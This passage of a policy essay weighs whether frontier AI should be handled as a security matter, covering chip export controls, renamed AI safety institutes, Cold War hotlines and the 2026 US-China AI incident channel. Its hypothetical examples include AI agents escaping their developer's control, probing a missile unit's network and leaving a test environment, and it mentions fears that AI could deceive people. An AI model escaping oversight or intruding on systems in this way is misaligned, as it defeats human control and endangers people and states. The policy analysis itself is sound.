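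In the European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (0.52). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU regulates AI as a product, much like a medical device. In the American texts, the closest words were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), which they read as reflecting an engineer's idea of safety. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the word most closely tied to it was "stability" (0.24). In the Chinese network, *anquan* also linked technical terms such as "model" and "data" to political ones such as "society". Guo and Zhang infer that Chinese officials do not separate a model's technical safety from the security of the state.

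The American result is weaker than it looks, because it seems to rest on one use each of "robustness" and "reliability", both close to the word "safety". Guo and Zhang count overlapping stretches of 15 words, so a word used once appears in 15 of them, which is exactly their count for "robustness". By the same arithmetic, the Chinese finding rests on about nine uses of "stability", nearly all close to *anquan*, and the European one on about 65 uses of "health".

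Guo and Zhang also assume at the start that all three governments have securitized AI, and ask what each did next, so their study cannot prove step (a). It does suggest that, if step (a) is true, different things are being treated as security matters. A Chinese official who calls a chatbot an *anquan* problem may be thinking of what it tells Chinese users about politics, whereas an arms control negotiator would be thinking of missiles.

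### Security talk in China

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize a domestic audience that includes local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology and the Communist Party's concern for its own survival make this audience receptive. Zeng warns that the approach could backfire by turning the industry inward and cutting it off from foreign ideas.

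This is securitization with an unusual purpose. Beijing needs local officials and private firms to put effort and money into a national plan, and an appeal to security is one way to get their attention. Securitization usually serves to win permission for emergency measures, which a one-party state seldom needs.

According to Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made Chinese leaders worry about losing the technological competition and about an American chatbot's effect on ideology and the security of the regime. They regulated generative AI and pushed Chinese companies to improve their own. The success of one of these companies, DeepSeek, then alarmed the United States. Zeng describes this sequence as a security dilemma, though it began with a consumer product that no government had ordered.

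China's planning documents mix security with economics. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI called it a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and encouraged military and civilian developers to share their work. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, traces Chinese policy from that plan through a 2018 Politburo session, at which Xi Jinping treated breakthroughs in AI as a source of national power, to the AI+ plan of August 2025. It finds that AI+ includes targets linked to artificial general intelligence, although the plan does not use the term. It also finds that Beijing wants both breakthroughs and widespread use of AI in the economy, and believes each helps the other.

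In a 2022 book, Zeng argues that economic aims come first in Chinese AI policy. Forsyth, reviewing the book for an American military journal (*Book Review*), accepts Zeng's evidence that the policy has many sides but is less persuaded that it lacks central direction. The disagreement affects step (a) because, if economic aims dominate, Chinese leaders may use the language of security mostly to get industrial policy carried out. A foreign reader who takes that language literally would then overestimate how far they have militarized AI.

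### Chip export controls

States' actions are harder to dismiss than their statements, and the clearest example is US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them, so that this technology would not help China's armed forces. It has revised the rules many times since. Although the rules apply to hardware, by 2026 their main purpose was to limit the models that Chinese companies could train.

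Export controls are also exempt from the advance notice, public comment period and delay before taking effect that most new federal rules require. In securitization theory's terms, this exemption is an exceptional procedure, but Congress made it permanent years ago and officials now use it routinely.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls on advanced chips in the name of national security. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. A seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, send China no more than half as many as it sells at home, and have an independent American laboratory test each shipment. The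 bureau said the change was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Trump instead cited jobs, manufacturing and benefits for taxpayers, as quoted in JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Ten months later the bureau tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centers, which the existing rules did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that will rent a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau thinks smuggling is more likely. The rule exempts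 systems that recommend products or videos, because these do not pose the same threat. That exemption counts somewhat in the government's favor, because it suggests that officials do not regard all AI as dangerous.

The Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, helped with this rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Treasury secretary had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict chip exports to a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to protect a fragile relationship with Beijing, and told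 reporters, "I understand both sides of it."

A president who weighs a danger against a trade truce is not treating it as a threat to survival. American chip policy therefore combines emergency procedures with ordinary bargaining among departments, companies and members of Congress with competing aims. It supports step (a), but it also shows how much politics can continue after officials have labeled a subject a security matter.

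### China's version of the objection

China's Commerce Ministry has criticized these controls in terms that closely resemble the securitization objection. When the United States tightened them in December 2024, the ministry accused it of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls. Two years earlier, China had challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. By invoking national security, the United States took a trade dispute away from the body that governments had set up to settle such disputes, which is what critics of securitization fear.

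Objectors should be careful about citing China as an ally, because its own conduct doesn't fully support their case. The day after the ministry's complaint, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, citing its national security. It also hasn't consistently wanted AI kept out of security forums. In 2022 its head of arms control asked the five recognized nuclear powers to discuss AI. China's complaint is about using security as an excuse to cut off supplies, and a government can object to that and still want to talk about AI with nuclear diplomats.

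### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test frontier models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office. Muller (2025) writes in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* that British policy had already been merging AI with cybersecurity since the release of ChatGPT, which some officials called a "Sputnik moment". Muller thinks technology companies' visions of the future had considerable influence on this shift, and found officials confused about whether they were preventing misuse of AI or defending systems against attack.

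The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had too often been a pretext for censorship and regulation, a complaint similar to the securitization objection. But he also told the center to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine AI systems from foreign adversaries. A year later, he invoked national security when he ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its newest models.

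The British institute still belongs to the science department and the American one to Commerce; neither moved to a defense ministry. By Leicht's test, which asks who makes the decisions, the renaming changed little. It did shift what the staff were supposed to study away from bias and other harms to ordinary users.

China's equivalent, a network of research bodies called the China AI Safety and Development Association, describes its purpose differently. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes its view that AI governance is "vital to the future of humanity". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, has an interest in finding such statements, and the association is not a regulator. Still, although the Chinese government mostly talks about its own safety, the association gives prominent Chinese scientists who fear that AI could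 deceive people a semi-official platform to talk about everyone's safety.

### Frontier models and the September accord

The United States took a harder line on the models themselves in 2026. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute paper, Fried argues that Washington has begun to treat frontier models as strategic assets comparable to advanced chips. Fried's evidence includes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Lutnick's June directive and the supervised release of GPT-5.6. The restrictions on Anthropic ended within weeks, reportedly after the company agreed to stronger safeguards and early government access to future models. Such access is voluntary under Trump's June executive order, so Fried overstates the case by writing that the order requires it from American companies.

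A French government advisory council, quoted by Fried, called the June episode "the materialization of the kill switch". The council saw the danger as dependence on a foreign supplier, which is also a security concern but has little to do with a model's ability to cause harm.

The strongest evidence against a sweeping version of step (a) is the agreement that Trump signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils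 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

On December 3, the companies and the chairs of the White House's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes is nonbinding. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

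The administration has securitized some of what frontier models can do and left the rest to corporate governance. The NSA tests models' hacking abilities in secret, but the same companies, often with the same models, check their own work on other risks by a date they agreed to. They rely on auditors, boards and control standards, which is how governments expect banks to manage risk. A government that saw frontier AI mainly as a threat to national survival would be unlikely to leave those checks to the companies.

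The US government's vocabulary is a poor guide to which of its measures treat AI as a security matter. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so the November chip rule restricts "advanced SI semiconductors". A count of alarming words would show a sudden increase that autumn, though the chips were the same as before.

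### What "already" can prove

States already treat advanced chips, AI-assisted hacking and, in China, what chatbots may say about politics as security matters. Security plays a much smaller part in how companies govern themselves and in the European rules that treat AI as a product. Views also differ between government offices. Both sides of the debate over the securitization objection can therefore find plenty of examples, and adding more will not settle it.

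Even if states already treat frontier AI as a security matter, that does not show that they should, though defenders sometimes argue as if it did. A government may be doing something it ought to stop. If officials have classified too much about AI, that is no reason to classify more, and an objector can oppose both the existing secrecy and a new forum that might extend it.

Step (a) works better as a causal claim. A forum's harm is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If security agencies already control most of what matters, they have little left to gain, so the forum may add little harm even if the existing arrangement is bad. Step (b) would then be true without anyone having to approve of the status quo.

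### The extra effect of a forum

Two imaginary countries join the same talks, where the agenda is for rivals to warn each other when an AI system escapes its developer's control.

In the first country, the law already requires AI companies to report such escapes to an intelligence agency, which classifies the reports. The agency's officials go to the talks and pass some warnings to the rival. Companies still report only to that agency, and outsiders lose no access because they never had any. The talks therefore change almost nothing. They could even reduce secrecy, because if the two governments publish a summary of their meeting, the public will learn something about AI accidents for the first time.

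In the second country, a civilian institute collects the reports, publishes most of them and employs foreign researchers to study them. The defense ministry leads the delegation to the talks. It wants to decide what the rival learns, so it takes over the reports and classifies them. Publication stops, the foreign researchers have to leave and companies start to deal with the ministry. The extra effect is large here, and the talks make premises 2 and 3 of the objection true.

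The talks may cause only part of any increase in the security agencies' role. Suppose that officials in the second country make 100 important decisions about frontier AI each year, and that security agencies make 10 of them before the talks and 40 two years later. If the government was about to pass a security law that would have raised the number to 35 anyway, the talks account for only 5 of the 30 added decisions. Defenders are right that domestic policy drives much of the change, but they have to show this for the country in question, and a high starting figure is not enough. An increase from 90 decisions to 91 could still do serious damage if the extra decision is whether the country's scientists may compare safety tests with their foreign colleagues.

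Real governments resemble both countries. In the United States, talks about AI-assisted hacking would be close to the first case, because the NSA already decides which models count as dangerous. Talks that covered companies' safety teams and audits would be closer to the second, because the September accord leaves these in civilian hands and some auditors might otherwise publish what they find. Britain and France belong to the group of five nuclear powers, and both have civilian bodies that a defense-led delegation could push aside.

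China's government already treats AI as a security matter, but largely as one of public order, handled by internet regulators and the police. A new forum would involve arms control officials and the army, who have different habits, so it could still change how China treats AI even though the issue is already highly securitized at home.

A government can roughly estimate the extra effect before it agrees to anything. It would list who now receives reports of AI accidents, who may publish them and which foreign scientists may see them. It would then ask each ministry that wants to join the talks which of these arrangements it would need to change.

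## Whether silence leaves the race unmanaged, and where else states can talk

A security forum might do little extra harm and still achieve nothing. Step (c) of the reply is that talks reduce dangers that silence does not, so its defenders need to show what such talks have achieved and that the alternative to them is silence. Governments that keep frontier AI away from nuclear diplomats can still discuss it elsewhere, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to do so.

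### Multiple-warhead missiles

In a well-known case from nuclear history, negotiators set no limits on missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had not yet tested any.

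In the spring of 1970, the American and Soviet governments each proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. The American version prohibited testing and deployment and required on-site inspection, but allowed production. The Soviet version prohibited production and deployment, but allowed testing and had no on-site inspection. The American plan would have prevented Soviet engineers from ever testing these missiles, which American engineers had already been flying for more than a year. The Soviet plan would have let them catch up, while the United States would have had to trust that Soviet factories weren't making the missiles. Each side rejected the other's offer, and neither tried very hard to combine the two. In April the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to stop deploying new strategic weapons, but in June the US Air Force began putting multiple-warhead missiles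 into silos.

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. The United States could therefore replace 550 single-warhead missiles with 550 that carried three each, gaining 1,100 warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and later filled 308 silos with missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each. By 1990, each country had a little over 10,000 strategic warheads under the counting rules of a later treaty. The Soviet total was roughly four times what it had been in 1972.

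Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations as President Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Later governments tried to undo the result with the START II treaty of 1993, which would have eliminated land-based multiple-warhead missiles but never took effect.

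Defenders of talks can learn from this that timing matters. A ban would have been easiest before the American tests of August 1968, when both sides would have given up about as much and neither could have tested in secret, because the other would have tracked the flights. After those tests, any ban on testing favored one side.

But the case is awkward for the reply, because American and Soviet officials did discuss MIRVs, in the kind of forum that defenders recommend, and still failed to limit them. The American armed forces wanted the missiles, and satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. An objector can add that the talks created demand for weapons. In June 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that his support for the SALT agreements depended on funding for new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. The Pentagon had wanted both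 before the talks, so the agreements gave Laird leverage to get them more than a reason to want them.

The same negotiators limited missile defenses by treaty that same week. Neither country had built many, and satellites could see the large radars. Frontier AI has more in common with the warheads. American companies are ahead, armed forces want the technology, and nobody outside a data center can see what the center is running. If the comparison holds, talks are unlikely to limit frontier AI soon, whoever conducts them.

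### What talks can do without limits

Rivals have gained a good deal from talks that set no limits on either side. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the US Navy launched aircraft toward it. To the Soviet Union, this could have looked like the United States joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to help the ship. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. The hotline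 let each government explain itself before the other had to guess its intentions, though it made neither friendlier.

The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is a September 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In 1988 they also opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange notifications around the clock. The Soviet center belonged to the defense ministry, but the American one belonged to the State Department, which shows that a civilian agency can run one end of a nuclear warning channel.

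The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with harassment between American and Soviet ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, gave them signals for announcing their movements, and had naval officers meet every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common even as the Soviet navy continued to grow. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, large American and Soviet fleets sailed close together in the Mediterranean without a major collision.

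This agreement counts somewhat against the objection, which treats military leadership and confidentiality as harms. Naval officers ran the agreement, mostly out of public view, and both facts seem to have helped, because the officers could discuss a near miss as a problem of seamanship. But warships belonged to navies from the start, whereas most frontier models belong to companies, whose engineers would understand an AI accident better than military officers would.

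These measures also depend on the other government answering. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese analysts have argued that rules for safe encounters reward the United States for sailing near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a speeding driver. AI companies might similarly take more risks if a warning system existed, though a hotline seems unlikely to reassure a company whose model had escaped.

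### The US-China AI dialogue

American and Chinese diplomats held a one-day dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never held a second round. The AI dialogue that started in 2026 came out of trade talks.

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, the issue Beijing had pressed most consistently to reopen, were not up for discussion.

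Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal. However, China National Radio's *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识* (2026) reports that a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman confirmed on September 24 that the vice premier and Bessent, as the lead officials for their countries, had held a first dialogue on AI within the existing economic and trade consultations.

Trump had low expectations for the summit in Washington that followed. He said AI would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But late on September 25 the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue would meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the announcement did not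 specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The Chinese side announced the same two arrangements under different names. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference may be only in vocabulary. It could still cause trouble if the two governments have to decide whether an accident, such as a fault in a fairly simple program, falls within the agreement.

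The presidents also agreed on a separate memorandum about crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Economic officials held the AI dialogue, while the armed forces were to have their own channel for crises.

This arrangement shows that states have options besides security talks and silence. The two leading AI powers agreed to exchange warnings about frontier AI through officials who normally deal with tariffs and investment. In Leicht's sense of securitization, which depends on who makes the decisions, this is about as civilian as talks between rivals could be. The case is less clear in the sense that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use, which depends on how people talk about a danger. Moving a subject to an economic forum does not remove the security language, and Bessent had proposed a warning system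 for national security events.

An economic forum has risks too. The September summit extended the two countries' tariff truce by only two months. If the truce collapsed, the officials arguing about tariffs would be the same ones responsible for AI warnings. The Carnegie Endowment's worry that nuclear forums would tie AI to unrelated disputes also applies to trade forums. Keeping chip controls out of the talks gives some protection, but it leaves Beijing with less to gain from talking.

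### Whether the November exchange took place

The two governments left most of the details for November. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what they might be. Officials could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The commentary also proposed giving more countries a say. It quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thought his state could start cooperating with China while the federal government moved more slowly.

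On October 8, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

On November 10 Bessent said in a speech in New York that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, a week after the speech, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. They had not announced a date for the dialogue either.

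Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to the Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese account does not mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

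Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also mean that the year's most clearly military commitment came from a meeting beside an economic summit and was announced by a treasury secretary. But "major" and "involvement" could mean many things, and Xi's broader remarks about human control do not confirm the American version.

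There is no public sign that the dialogue itself met in November. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month. The White House had promised only another "exchange" by November, so either government could say that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted as one. That conversation produced an undefined agreement on guardrails and, in the American account, a promise about military decisions, but no published rules for the incident channel. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

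The episode weakens the simple argument for using economic talks instead of security talks. Economic officials agreed quickly to talk about frontier AI, but they have been slower to decide how a warning would work. Nuclear diplomats would not necessarily have done better, since the two countries' nuclear talks have been suspended since 2024, but they have more experience of writing down what counts as an incident.

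### What an incident channel could manage

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and channel are best understood as confidence-building measures. Their purpose is to make each government less opaque to the other, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. They are not arms control, because they do not slow either country's AI development, change the balance between the two, or include any means of verification or enforcement.

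In the reply, "unmanaged" could mean that nothing limits how fast states and companies build more capable models. In that sense, the race was as unmanaged after September as before. Lonergan notes that Trump said that month, "whoever wins AI wins." The word could also mean that rivals have no way to explain an accident to each other, and here the channel could help a good deal. Defenders of security talks have a stronger case with this second meaning. The record of the hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement supports it, whereas the MIRV case gives little reason to expect limits.

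How much the channel could help depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether it has a permanent staff and an agreed threshold for reporting incidents. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape late one night and start probing the network of a Chinese missile unit. An engineer has to notice and tell the company's managers, who have to tell the government. An official then has to decide whether the escape is serious enough to report, find a Chinese counterpart who is awake and explain what the agents are doing. That counterpart has to reach the missile unit's commanders, who may already believe they are under attack. The whole sequence might take half an hour with the staff and threshold in place, but without them officials could spend that long arguing over whether to call.

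The American and Chinese experts who proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI had this sort of emergency in mind, when there are only minutes to judge an attack. A warning channel addresses that problem, but as far as the public can tell, the one agreed in September does not yet meet the experts' standard of speed. Christopher LaRoche made a related criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes. LaRoche pointed to Cold War crisis contacts as a model but argued that the two countries still lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a shared idea of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

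A channel also cannot guarantee honesty. A government might describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident, or say nothing because a report would embarrass one of its leading companies. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but that mistrust and accusations of AI theft hinder it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. For instance, each side could easily describe the warning signs of an agent that has left its test environment without saying which of its own models had done so.

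Some people want the dialogue to go further. The commentary from the Chinese broadcaster's account suggested that governments should face consequences for failing to report an incident, which would bring a voluntary measure closer to an obligation. Abiri points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is a step in that direction, but comparing methods is much easier than agreeing on duties. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position leaves room for a bilateral agreement, but little for one that binds American companies.

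A more ambitious dialogue would also revive some of the concerns behind the securitization objection, because each government would need more power over its own companies. Holding the talks in an economic forum makes it a little more likely that a civilian institute would get this power, because the forum's officials have no military staff to give the work to. Each government would still decide for itself which body gets the power.

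### Four places to talk

Besides the US-China dialogue and nuclear stability talks, states can discuss frontier AI through a civilian process at the United Nations and a network of government testing bodies.

The UN General Assembly created its Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel in August 2025. The dialogue covers only nonmilitary uses of AI, and its first two meetings were planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The network of AI institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. Members have run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same models. In one exercise they tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.

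| Forum | Who leads | What it publishes | Can anyone check commitments? | Do the relevant powers attend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier | Short statements by each government | No | Yes, but only the two leading AI powers |
| Nuclear stability talks | Arms control diplomats and defense officials | Little during the talks, more if they produce a treaty | Yes under past US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, but the last one expired in February 2026 | Depends on the format; the US-China nuclear talks stopped in 2024 |
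| UN Global Dialogue | Diplomats from member states, as co-chairs | A summary by the co-chairs | No | Every UN member may attend, but the United States opposes global AI rules |
| Network of AI institutes | Government technical bodies | Test methods and results | In part, because members can repeat tests on a released model | The United States and several allies attend, but China does not |

None of them does well on all four points. The US-China dialogue suits an incident between those two governments, but other countries whose hospitals or banks an escaped AI system might reach have no seat and learn very little about the talks, since each government publishes only a brief summary. The UN dialogue gives those countries a voice and is the best answer to Brazil's complaint about leaving AI to the Security Council. It is a poor place to report an emergency, though, because a delegate from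 one of nearly 200 countries can ask a superpower to explain an accident but cannot make it answer.

The institutes know the most about models. If a company says a released model refuses to help with cyberattacks, two institutes can run the same test and compare results. None of the other forums now offers this much checking for AI. But the institutes can only test models that companies choose to make available, so their tests can't show whether a government has secretly built a model or kept a promise not to. China's absence is an obvious gap, which American and Chinese technical bodies could partly fill by working together under the bilateral dialogue. That would also assign Bessent's proposed exchange on testing to people who test models for a living.

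Nuclear talks have the strongest record of checking commitments, because past treaties allowed inspections. That advantage is smaller for AI, because inspecting a model may help a rival copy it. Defense officials can also speak for armed forces, which no civilian forum can do. A treasury official, for example, cannot promise that a general will ignore a false alarm, or explain how an AI system might affect the survival of a country's missile submarines.

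It is therefore most useful to divide the talks by subject. AI in nuclear command and AI that hunts submarines belong with the officials who control nuclear weapons, and few objectors would mind. Civilian bodies can handle safety test comparisons and reports of ordinary accidents, which would limit the transfer of control in premise 2 and the unnecessary secrecy in premise 3. Governments worried about how AI is used in their schools or hospitals have good reason to prefer the UN.

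The difficult cases start in one category and move into another. The escaped agents in the missile unit's network begin as a company's accident, so the economic channel is the natural place to report them. But they may become a military crisis within minutes, and the September memorandum is meant to cover those. The governments would need a rule for passing a warning from one channel to the other, and a Chinese commander would need a reason to believe a warning that came from the US Treasury. Neither government has said publicly how this would work.
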